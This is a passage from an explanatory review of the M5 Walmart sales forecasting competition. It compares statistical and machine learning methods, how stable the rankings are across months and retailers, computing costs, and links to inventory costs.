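The variables reduced the overall error of exponential smoothing by about 6% and that of ARIMA by about 13%. Without them, the error of exponential smoothing was 0.200 higher than the winner's. The variables reduced it by 0.041, closing about a fifth of the gap. For ARIMA, they closed 0.105 of a 0.276 gap, or nearly two fifths.

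The comparison is cleaner for total sales, which the top-down benchmarks forecast directly rather than by dividing another forecast. There the two variables closed 44% of the gap for exponential smoothing and 58% for ARIMA. The two methods ended up with similar scores, so ARIMA's larger gain partly reflects its worse starting point.

These figures probably understate the value of the information. The benchmarks didn't use prices, and they applied the variables only to the forecast of total sales, which they then split among products in fixed shares. If the total forecast rises by 5% on a SNAP day, the forecast for every product rises by 5%, including hobby products, which customers can't buy with the benefit. This may be why the variables didn't improve accuracy at level 12.

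Information is unlikely to explain the whole gap, though. If ES_bu had gained the same 13% as ARIMA, it would have scored about 0.583, still behind the team in fiftieth place (0.576). With a 6% gain, it would have scored about 0.633.

The remaining difference reflects pooling, averaging, the choice of loss function and careful testing, as well as the use of machine learning. The organisers' machine learning benchmarks, which had no calendar information, scored between 0.961 and 1.065, far worse than ES_bu. The benefit of extra information also depends on the type of model. A pooled model can learn the effect of a price cut from thousands of products, while a separate ARIMA model for one sparse series may have only two price cuts to learn from. Adding prices would therefore improve the ARIMA model much less than LightGBM.

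### Statistical forecasts of single products

The case for machine learning is weakest at the product levels. At level 12, the average of bottom-up and top-down exponential smoothing forecasts scored 0.905, better than six of the top 50 entries, including Anderer's, and only 2.4% worse than the winner. It did not use prices, events or a pooled model.

The organisers ranked the top 50 teams and ES_bu on every series. ES_bu had a better average rank than nine of the teams, although all nine had beaten it by at least 14% on the official score.

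*Blending gradient boosted trees and neural networks* reports that a mixture of ARIMA and exponential smoothing had lower errors than the team's own models at levels 10 to 12 in the validation month, though the mixture's overall score was very poor. This advantage did not carry over to the official test the next month, when the organisers' average of bottom-up exponential smoothing and ARIMA scored 0.907 at level 12, compared with 0.880 for the team's entry. The two mixtures may have differed in their details.

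### The Uncertainty contest

The best result for a statistical method came from M5 Uncertainty. Teams had to forecast nine quantiles for each of the 42,840 series (Makridakis, Spiliotis and colleagues, *The M5 uncertainty competition*, 2021). A quantile is a value that sales should stay at or below with a given probability, and the nine probabilities ranged from 0.5% to 99.5%.

The score used pinball loss. For the quantile with probability $u$, the loss is

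$$\text{loss} = \begin{cases} u\,(y-q) & \text{if sales } y \text{ are at or above the forecast } q\\ (1-u)\,(q-y) & \text{if sales are below it}\end{cases}$$

If a team forecasts that a product will sell at most 3 units with a probability of 97.5%, the loss is 0.975 × 2 = 1.95 when it sells 5 but only 0.025 × 2 = 0.05 when it sells 1, because sales should fall below a high quantile on most days. To calculate the final score, where lower is better, the organisers scaled these losses by each series' past daily changes and weighted the series by dollar sales, as in the Accuracy contest.

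The Lokad team's statistical model came sixth of 909 entries overall, with 0.162 against the winner's 0.154. At level 12, however, it came first, with 0.264. Its score there was about 12% better than that of the exponential smoothing benchmark. de Rezende and colleagues describe a model that updates an underlying level of sales, $z_t$, once a day:

$$\text{expected sales}_t = z_t\,l_t, \qquad z_{t+1} = a\,\frac{y_t}{l_t} + (1-a)\,z_t$$

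The factor $l_t$ combines the effects of the weekday, the month, the day of the month and special events. Suppose a product has a level of 0.4 and a Saturday factor of 1.25, so its expected Saturday sales are 0.5 units. If it sells 2, the model divides by 1.25 to remove the Saturday effect, which gives 1.6. With $a = 0.05$, the new level is 0.05 × 1.6 + 0.95 × 0.4 = 0.46. If Sunday's factor is 1.2, expected sales for Sunday are 0.55 units.

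The team used the negative binomial distribution, which covers only whole numbers from zero upwards, to turn the expected value into a range of likely sales. Its variance is the mean multiplied by $1+\theta$, and the model estimates $\theta$ separately for each series. The distribution suits retail sales because they usually vary more from day to day than pure chance would produce.

The model used neither prices nor machine learning, but it was not purely local. It took the factors from store-department sales, so products in the same department of a store shared them. Part of its success may therefore come from sharing information across products, as pooled LightGBM models do. The result also concerns ranges of sales, for which a suitable distribution matters a great deal, so it does not show that the model would have led at level 12 in the Accuracy contest.

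Kolassa tested even simpler methods on the Uncertainty data. One used the quantiles of each series' entire sales history as the forecast for every future day. Another did this separately for each weekday. They scored 0.312 and 0.310 at level 12, where Kolassa judged them competitive with the top 50 entries. On total sales the same methods scored about 0.50, compared with 0.081 for the Lokad model. A single product's sales history is a good guide to the range of its future sales, but forecasting total sales also requires predicting weekly and seasonal patterns well.

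Nodalpoints, which won a prize in the Uncertainty contest, combined machine learning forecasts with simple statistics from each series. It first multiplied the forecasts by fixed factors to get quantiles. At level 12, it gave these quantiles only 20% of the weight, with 70% going to quantiles of the product's own daily sales over the last year and the last 28 days, and 10% to quantiles of its weekly sales. At level 11, past sales had only 9% of the weight. The team credits these corrections with lifting it into a prizewinning position, though it tuned the weights on a single month. The method is not strictly a hybrid, because past quantiles are not a time-series model.

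### Predictions made before the contest

The organisers sent ten predictions about M5 to the editor of the *International Journal of Forecasting* five days before the launch. This was sensible because it is easy to explain a method's success once it has won. Bojer and Meldgaard (2020), who were not organisers, similarly published nine hypotheses based on earlier Kaggle contests in a preprint dated two weeks before M5 ended.

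*Predicting/hypothesizing the findings of the M5 competition* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, 2022) compares the organisers' predictions with the results. The organisers conclude that averaging forecasts, using explanatory variables, and modelling seasons and special days remain critical, and that pooling and machine learning show great potential, but that simple local statistical methods "may still be competitive" for very detailed data and for the extremes of the range of likely sales.

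That conclusion is more cautious than their preprint's claim that machine learning is superior, and it fits the scores better. The leading machine learning entries were far ahead only at levels 1 to 9, so a retailer that forecasts only single products would have seen a much smaller difference.

### Comparisons in 2025 and 2026

Recent research on M5 shows large differences between versions of the same kind of model. *The Nixtlaverse* ran five methods with fixed, untuned settings. The table gives the MASE, averaged with equal weight over all product-store series and three 28-day periods, and the WRMSSE for the last period. The final column compares forecast sales in that period with actual sales.

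| Method | MASE | WRMSSE | Forecast total as a share of actual sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential smoothing | 1.050 | 0.673 | 99% |
| Seasonal naive | 1.196 | 0.847 | 99% |
| Croston | 1.073 | 0.957 | 103% |
| LightGBM | 1.568 | 1.045 | 106% |
| NHITS (neural network) | 0.874 | 1.888 | 70% |

The seasonal naive and Croston scores match the M5 organisers' to three decimal places, so the WRMSSE figures can be compared with the official standings. On WRMSSE, the statistical and naive methods beat both machine learning methods.

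This is not a fair ranking of model families, as the paper stresses. Its untuned LightGBM model had only sales from 7, 14 and 28 days earlier, the weekday and the month as inputs. A tuned LightGBM model in *Forecasting Retail Sales at Every Grain* had an error of 0.551 on the same days, and the 2020 winner had an error of 0.520. The untuned model had twice the winner's error, although both used LightGBM. That gap is more than three times the winner's lead over ES_bu.

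NHITS had the best MASE and the worst WRMSSE. Its default training minimises absolute error, which on sparse series favours forecasts near zero. The forecasts had low absolute error but added up to only 70% of actual sales. Training the network three more times from different random starting points gave WRMSSE scores between 1.732 and 1.888, so an unlucky starting point was not the cause. The paper suggests that the loss function was, but this was not tested by retraining the network with a different one. Other networks have done much better on M5 data. The two-part network of Salatiello and colleagues scored 0.620, though it was evaluated on sales from different days.

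None of the five methods is a hybrid. *Forecasting Retail Sales at Every Grain* comes closest to a controlled test of one. In its experiment, reconciling LightGBM's product forecasts with exponential smoothing forecasts for the higher levels made them less accurate. But reconciliation is only one way of mixing models, so this result is little evidence of whether averaging LightGBM with a good statistical forecast of the same series would help.

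Pretrained models, the newest competitors, are trained on large collections of series from many sources and can then forecast new data without further training. M5 is a poor test for such models because the organisers published the test sales after the contest. If a model's training data included the full M5 data, it contained the 28 days the model has to forecast, and a low error may partly reflect memorisation. *AME-TS* leaves out many recent general-purpose models for this reason, and *The Nixtlaverse* does not cover pretrained models at all. Before comparing a pretrained model's score with the 2020 standings, a reader should check that its training data contained no M5 sales after 22 May 2016.

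## Whether the ranking would repeat and the findings hold for other retailers

If the M5 test period had been a different month, the leading teams would probably have finished in a different order. The evidence for pooled tree models as a type is stronger than the evidence for any one team's version, but it is weakest for single products, the level at which stores order stock. The contest did not test whether better forecasts save money, and later simulations on the same data had mixed results.

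### How to measure whether a ranking would repeat

A ranking helps a forecaster choose a method only if similar data would produce much the same order. Hewamalage and colleagues call this rank stability. They measure it by ranking the same teams on many pairs of comparable sets of series and averaging the correlation between the two rankings in each pair.

For $n$ teams, where $d_i$ is the difference between team $i$'s two ranks, the correlation is

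$$1-\frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

The rank correlation is 1 if the two orders are identical, about 0 if they are unrelated, and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. For example, five teams might finish in the order A, B, C, D, E on one set of series and B, D, C, A, E on the other. Team A moves by three places, B by one and D by two, so the squares of these moves add up to 14. The correlation is 1 − (6 × 14)/(5 × 24), or 0.3.

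Hewamalage and colleagues had no second set of Walmart data, so they split the 30,490 product-store series at random into two halves and added up the series within each half to get the higher levels. They did this 76 times. Under the official score, the top five teams' rankings in the two halves had an average correlation of 0.29, about the same as in the example. Even 15,245 series from the same stores on the same days were too few to show reliably which of the five was best.

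| Error measure | Top 5 | Top 10 | Top 20 | Top 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official score | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.24 | 0.56 |
| Average absolute error in dollars | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| Absolute error as a share of sales | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| RMSSE, plain average over all series | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The plain average in the last row is almost perfectly stable because the product series dominate it. Hewamalage and colleagues point out that ranking the teams alphabetically would also be perfectly stable, so high stability alone does not make a score useful.

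### Rankings in different weeks

The same researchers also compared the first 14 days of the test period with the last 14. The table gives the correlations for the top 50 teams under the official measure.

| Level | Random halves of the series | First and last 14 days |
|---|---|---|
| 1 Total | 0.80 | 0.24 |
| 3 Store | 0.63 | 0.16 |
| 5 Department | 0.60 | −0.13 |
| 9 Store and department | 0.76 | 0.39 |
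| 10 Product | 0.93 | 0.77 |
| 12 Product and store | 0.93 | 0.74 |
| All levels | 0.56 | −0.14 |

The teams' order in the first two weeks seems to have given no useful information about their order in the last two. The overall correlation was −0.14, meaning that teams that did well in the first two weeks tended to do worse in the last two, but two unrelated rankings of 50 teams would give a correlation at least that far from zero about a third of the time.

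The last 14 days are also further from the end of the known sales, and some methods may forecast better at short range than at long range. This can't be the main cause of the ranking changes, because the product-level forecasts reached just as far ahead and their rankings stayed fairly stable.

For total sales, the correlation was 0.80 between random halves but only 0.24 between the two fortnights. Random halves of the series cover the same days in the same stores. If a team's forecasts are too high in the week of a holiday, they are likely to be too high in both halves, so the two rankings agree. Different weeks don't share such errors, so the random halves make the ranking on total sales look more repeatable than it is.

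The overall score was less stable than the score at any single level. Hewamalage and colleagues suggest that this is because different teams do well at different levels, so a small change in the errors at one level can reorder the combined ranking. They also tried a score with only level 1 (total sales) and level 12 (individual product-store series). The top 50 ranking stayed nearly as stable as at level 12 alone as long as total sales had a weight of no more than about 5%. At that weight, total sales still count about 1,500 times as much as an average product-store series.

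Hewamalage and colleagues conclude that fine distinctions based on the M5 ranking are unreliable, but that broad conclusions, such as the effectiveness of decision trees, are likely to hold. They did not test whether the broad conclusions hold, but the margins in the competition suggest they would. The winner's score was 0.151 better than that of ES_bu, but only 0.016 better than the fifth-placed team's.

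### Ranking the teams series by series

The order of the teams also depends on how much each series counts. When the organisers averaged each team's ranks over all 42,840 series, counting every series equally, the order was very different from the official one. They used a test called multiple comparisons with the best, which also puts a margin of error around each average. If the resulting ranges for two methods do not overlap, the difference between them is statistically significant.

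| Team | Place on the official score | Place by average rank |
|---|---|---|
| YJ_STU | 1 | 13 |
| Matthias | 2 | 47 |
| mf | 3 | 6 |
| monsaraida | 4 | 17 |
| Alan Lahoud | 5 | 29 |
| SHJ | 8 | 1 |
| golubyatniks | 48 | 5 |

In M4, the five methods with the best scores were also the top five by average rank. The organisers infer that the M5 winners concentrated on expensive, fast-selling products and sacrificed accuracy on the rest.

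Another possible explanation is that the winners' largest gains were at levels 1 to 9, which account for most of the official score but barely affect the average-rank test because they contain so few series. The result for golubyatniks fits this explanation, because that team was strong on single products and weak on total sales.

The margins of error in this test are probably too narrow because the series are not independent. Every series at levels 1 to 11 is a sum of level 12 series, and products in the same store share many of the same shocks. But the change in order between the two rankings is much too large for this dependence to explain.

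### The same methods in five different months

Ma and Fildes tested most directly whether the winning approach works in other months. They added a local benchmark to the same five-period test that compared pooled bottom-up and middle-out LightGBM models. This benchmark fitted a separate regression to each product-store series, using prices, the calendar and events but no past sales. They also reran the winner's published code. The table gives the overall WRMSSE.

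| Period in 2016 | Local regression | Pooled, recursive | Pooled, direct | Middle-out | Winner's method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 28 February | 0.852 | 0.597 | 0.680 | 0.534 | 0.617 |
| 29 February to 27 March | 0.706 | 0.669 | 0.683 | 0.631 | 0.632 |
| 28 March to 24 April | 0.592 | 0.658 | 0.515 | 0.509 | 0.518 |
| 25 April to 22 May (validation) | 0.661 | 0.477 | 0.652 | 0.576 | 0.634 |
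| 23 May to 19 June (test) | 0.669 | 0.660 | 0.510 | 0.567 | 0.518 |
| Average | 0.696 | 0.612 | 0.608 | 0.563 | 0.584 |

At level 12, both pooled bottom-up models beat the local regressions in all five periods, the recursive one by 9% to 11%. This is good evidence that their advantage on single products was not due to one lucky month. It is weaker evidence for pooling itself, because the methods also differed in model type and inputs. The local regressions were also not a strong benchmark, since they scored 0.953 at level 12 in the test month, worse than the 0.915 for ES_bu.

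The pooled bottom-up models' accuracy was erratic at the higher levels. The recursive model's error on total sales rose from 0.213 in the validation month to 0.537 in the test month, while the direct model's fell sharply. Ma and Fildes attribute these swings to correlations between different products' errors, which training does not account for. The recursive model's errors were less correlated than those of the other pooled models in the validation month, but in the test month they were the most correlated at the most aggregated levels.

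The winner's six component models were just as inconsistent. The recursive models trained per store were the best of the six in the validation month (0.474) and the worst in the test month (0.667). Averaging all six avoided the worst results, but it beat the best component in only two of the five periods. The fourth-placed team's results also varied, with scores of 0.613 in the validation month and 0.535 in the test month, and Ma and Fildes report that the team was very surprised to finish fourth.

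Ma and Fildes say this inconsistency makes the final M5 ranking "somewhat of a lottery" and recommend that future contests score forecasts over several periods. Their experiment supports the recommendation, but it can't show who would have won in another month, because they reran only one team's complete method. Their middle-out model had a better average than the winner's, but they developed it after the sales were public, so the comparison was not blind.

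The most accurate combination in their tests used the middle-out model for levels 1 to 9 and the recursive pooled model for the product levels, then reconciled the two. Its error averaged 0.556 over the five periods. Reconciling local regressions for all twelve levels gave an average of 0.813, worse than the 0.696 from adding up the product-store regressions. Reconciliation improved accuracy when the higher-level forecasts were good and reduced it when they were poor.

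Ma and Fildes also scored the N-BEATS forecasts that Anderer used to adjust the second-placed entry. On total sales, N-BEATS scored 0.344 in the test month and 0.585 in the validation month. Anderer's final entry scored 0.186 on total sales in the test month, so its summed product forecasts were much more accurate than the N-BEATS forecast used to adjust them. This is possible because Anderer took only the general level of sales from N-BEATS. The result suggests that an accurate separate forecast of the total was not the main reason for the entry's success.

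### How Walmart's sales compare with those of two other retailers

All of these tests use the same ten stores. To find out whether Walmart's sales resemble those of other shops, Theodorou and colleagues compared the M5 series with data from 54 stores in Ecuador run by the grocery retailer Corporación Favorita, and from a Greek supermarket chain with 227 stores. The Greek data run to May 2020 and include the first COVID-19 lockdown.

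| | Walmart (M5) | Corporación Favorita | Greek chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of series | 30,490 | 174,654 | 7,248 |
| Average length in days | 1,507 | 1,114 | 748 |
| Smooth | 7% | 23% | 11% |
| Erratic | 3% | 21% | 18% |
| Intermittent | 73% | 25% | 30% |
| Lumpy | 17% | 31% | 42% |

Theodorou and colleagues described each series with 42 statistics, such as its share of zeros and the strength of its trend. They then placed all the series on a two-dimensional map, with similar series close together, and divided the map into 900 squares. Only 2.5% of the Corporación Favorita series and 0.4% of the Greek series fell in squares with no M5 series. They conclude that the differences between the datasets are small and that the M5 findings can be relevant to other retailers.

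The test does not fully support this conclusion. A square counts as covered if it contains even one M5 series, so the map shows that M5 includes nearly every kind of series found at the other two retailers, but not that it includes them in similar proportions. Almost three quarters of M5 series are intermittent with fairly steady sale sizes, compared with 25% to 30% at the other retailers. A method that does well on M5 because it handles such series well could do worse on average at those retailers.

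Theodorou and colleagues also did not test forecasting methods against each other on the other retailers' data, and they left out prices, promotions and other explanatory variables. The study covers only physical shops that mainly sell groceries, and they acknowledge that online shops and sellers of medicines or electronics may have different sales patterns. The M5 organisers co-wrote the study, so they had an interest in the answer.

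Earlier and later contests provide more direct evidence about methods. The organisers note that the winner of an earlier Kaggle contest on Corporación Favorita's sales also used LightGBM. The winner of the more recent VN2 contest, which used weekly sales from another retailer, relied on a single pooled model. These results support using pooled machine learning models for retail sales in general, but they don't show how much better such models are than a well-chosen statistical method, since contest winners are the best of many attempts.

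### Promotions and spare parts

Kolassa argues that Walmart is not a typical retailer because it keeps prices constantly low and runs few promotions. Sales without large promotional peaks are easier for exponential smoothing to forecast. Kolassa thinks this is probably why so few teams beat ES_bu. Corporación Favorita and the Greek chain both use promotions and discounts to drive sales.

If Kolassa is right, M5 understates the advantage that machine learning would have at most other retailers. Exponential smoothing cannot account for a product being half price next week, whereas LightGBM can learn from earlier price cuts. But promotions can be more complicated than a simple price cut. A shop might offer 20% off three units of one product to customers who also buy another at full price and show a coupon. Someone has to turn that offer into numbers that a model can use, and few past promotions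 may resemble it. Kolassa therefore expects retailers to keep needing forecasters who understand the business.

Results from outside retail show how much the best method can depend on the data. Chin, Cheng and Gunawan (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Service*, tested 38 methods on monthly demand for 3,828 spare parts at a logistics company. About 70% of the monthly figures are zero, and the data include little besides past demand. The table gives the rank of selected methods by their error in forecasting total demand over six months, on the company's data and on a sample of 500 parts from the public RAF data set.

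| Method | Logistics company | RAF |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted moving average | 1 | 7 |
| LightGBM trained to forecast a quantile | 9 | 1 |
| XGBoost | 23 | 20 |
| Croston's method | 35 | 31 |

A weighted moving average was the most accurate of the 38 methods on the company's parts, and one version of LightGBM was the most accurate on RAF. XGBoost, which also builds trees in sequence, did poorly on both. Accuracy is therefore hard to predict from the model family without knowing how the forecaster trained the model. The results suggest that the success of tree models in M5 depended partly on patterns and information that sparse demand elsewhere may lack. Spare parts have no Saturday peaks or holiday sales, so the results are not evidence against using tree models in a supermarket.

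### What the extra accuracy costs

The winner used 220 models, and its error was 22.4% lower than that of ES_bu overall but only 3.4% lower at level 12. Many of these models may have been unnecessary. In the tests by Ma and Fildes, the winner's 70 recursive store-department models had an average error of 0.577 over the five periods, slightly better than the 0.584 of the full set. Those 70 models were chosen after the results were known, as the best of the six components, but the comparison shows that the other 150 added little on average.

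Petropoulos, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues (2022), in *Wielding Occam's razor*, compared exponential smoothing with a simplified copy of the winning method. They used the 28,298 product-store series with more than two years of data and tested the methods on 13 successive 28-day periods, about a year in total. They weighted all series equally.

For series with zeros, the exponential smoothing software chose among six versions of the model, with or without a trend and a weekly pattern. The researchers also tried leaving out the two versions in which a trend continues indefinitely at the same rate, which left four.

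| Method | Average RMSSE | Computing time per series |
|---|---|---|
| Simplified copy of the winning method | 0.717 | 0.710 seconds |
| Exponential smoothing, six candidates | 0.713 | 0.603 seconds |
| Exponential smoothing, four candidates | 0.714 | 0.416 seconds |

Over a full year, exponential smoothing was at least as accurate as the LightGBM models on single products, and the reduced set took 41% less computing time. This is the best evidence in the M5 data for simple methods, because it covers many more months than the contest did.

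But the copy left out the winner's recursive models, and the paper does not list prices among the copy's inputs. Petropoulos and colleagues say that recursive models brought no significant improvement in preliminary tests. In the reruns by Ma and Fildes, however, the recursive store models were 1% to 3% more accurate than the direct ones at level 12 in every period. A difference of that size would be enough to reverse the result in the table. The comparison also does not cover store or department totals, where the winner's gains were largest.

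The researchers estimate what the difference in computing time would cost Walmart. They assume 5,000 stores with 200,000 products each, so each round of forecasting covers a billion series. At $0.05 per hour of processor time, a round would cost $9,850 with the LightGBM models and $5,800 with the reduced set. The reduced set would therefore save about $210,000 a year for weekly forecasts, or $1.5 million for daily ones.

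Even the daily figure is only about $300 per store per year. Better forecasts would cover the extra computing cost if they prevented a few dollars of waste or lost sales per store each week. The cost matters more for Walmart's online shop, which has far more combinations of product and postal area. Petropoulos and colleagues estimate the possible saving there at $38 million to $59 million a year, assuming 1% of the combinations need daily forecasts.

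Computing is only part of the cost, because staff also have to build the models, keep their inputs up to date and explain odd results. Kolassa points out that a retailer producing millions of forecasts a day will always have a few bad ones, and that these can make store staff distrust the whole system. If the forecaster can't explain an error, staff may start overriding the forecasts. Kolassa advises comparing any expensive method with a simple benchmark first. The organisers also leave open whether the gains justify the cost. They write that companies will keep using the simple benchmarks if the new methods prove too expensive or need special tuning.

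### Whether better forecasts reduce stock costs

The organisers argue that small gains in accuracy can considerably reduce stock. They could not test this in M5 because they had no data on Walmart's storage costs, delivery schedules or lost sales.

Kolassa doubts the claim, partly because stores often have to order in packs. He used six simple methods to forecast the level that a product's daily sales should stay within 97.5% of the time. Depending on the method, 73% to 90% of these forecasts were six units or fewer, at most half of a typical pack of 12. Two methods that disagree by a unit will therefore often lead to the same order. The argument is weaker during promotions, when a store may sell many packs of a product in a day.

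There is another reason the most accurate forecast may not be the cheapest to use. Take again the product that sells nothing on seven days out of ten, one unit on two days and three units on one day. Suppose each unit left over at the end of a day costs the store $1 and each missed sale costs $5.

| Stock at the start of each day | Average leftover cost | Average cost of missed sales | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
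| 0 units | $0.00 | $2.50 | $2.50 |
| 1 unit | $0.70 | $1.00 | $1.70 |
| 2 units | $1.60 | $0.50 | $2.10 |
| 3 units | $2.50 | $0.00 | $2.50 |

The store should stock one unit, twice the product's average sales. If it stocks whatever the model forecasts, a model that forecasts one unit will cost it less than a model that correctly forecasts the average of 0.5, although the second would get a better official M5 score. A store can avoid this problem by forecasting the range of likely sales, as in the Uncertainty contest, or by adding a suitable reserve to the average.

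In *Beyond Accuracy*, Marik, Saha and Chatterjee (2026) simulated stock costs for the first Foods department in the California stores. As in the example, a leftover unit cost 1 and a missed sale cost 5. Each day's order equalled the forecast. Error here is the root mean squared error in units.

| Method | Error | Average daily cost | Share of demand met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 2.909 | 4.521 | 53% |
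| Exponential smoothing | 2.677 | 4.182 | 58% |
| XGBoost, pooled | 2.294 | 3.839 | 61% |
| LSTM (neural network), pooled | 2.207 | 3.704 | 62% |
| Temporal CNN (neural network), pooled | 2.260 | 3.674 | 63% |

The pooled machine learning models led to costs 8% to 12% lower than exponential smoothing did, which supports the organisers' view. But the simulation is not very realistic. No supermarket would accept meeting only about 60% of demand, and with missed sales costing five times as much as leftovers, a sensible store would order more than the average forecast. The models also forecast only one day ahead, so they could use the previous day's sales, unlike most M5 forecasts. The method with the lowest cost was not the most accurate, although the difference was small.

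More detailed simulations suggest otherwise. Theodorou, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos (2025), in *Forecast accuracy and inventory performance*, tested various ordering rules on the M5 data and included the costs of holding stock, placing orders and losing sales. They found that accuracy matters more when holding stock costs at least as much as losing sales. When lost sales cost more, the most accurate method may not be the best for the store, especially if the product sells intermittently and the store can reorder often and receive deliveries quickly. Many supermarket products fit that description. Two of the authors organised M5, so this is a notable qualification of the claim that small gains in accuracy lead to considerable savings.

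In the spare-parts study, the more accurate methods tended to complete fewer orders. Chin and colleagues replayed 20,330 real orders and counted each as a success only if every part was in stock. Across the 38 methods, the correlation between the accuracy ranking and the ranking by completed orders was −0.555. Methods that forecast too much led the company to hold more stock, which helped it fill orders. But this measure does not subtract the cost of the extra stock, so a method that always forecast far too much would score very well. Chin and colleagues also cite earlier work that found a weak positive link between accuracy and stock performance on M5 data.

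A retailer could answer the question for its own stores by applying its actual ordering rules, pack sizes and delivery days to past sales, once with forecasts from exponential smoothing and once with forecasts from a pooled model. Kolassa calls for published studies of this kind and notes that most existing research makes up these details.
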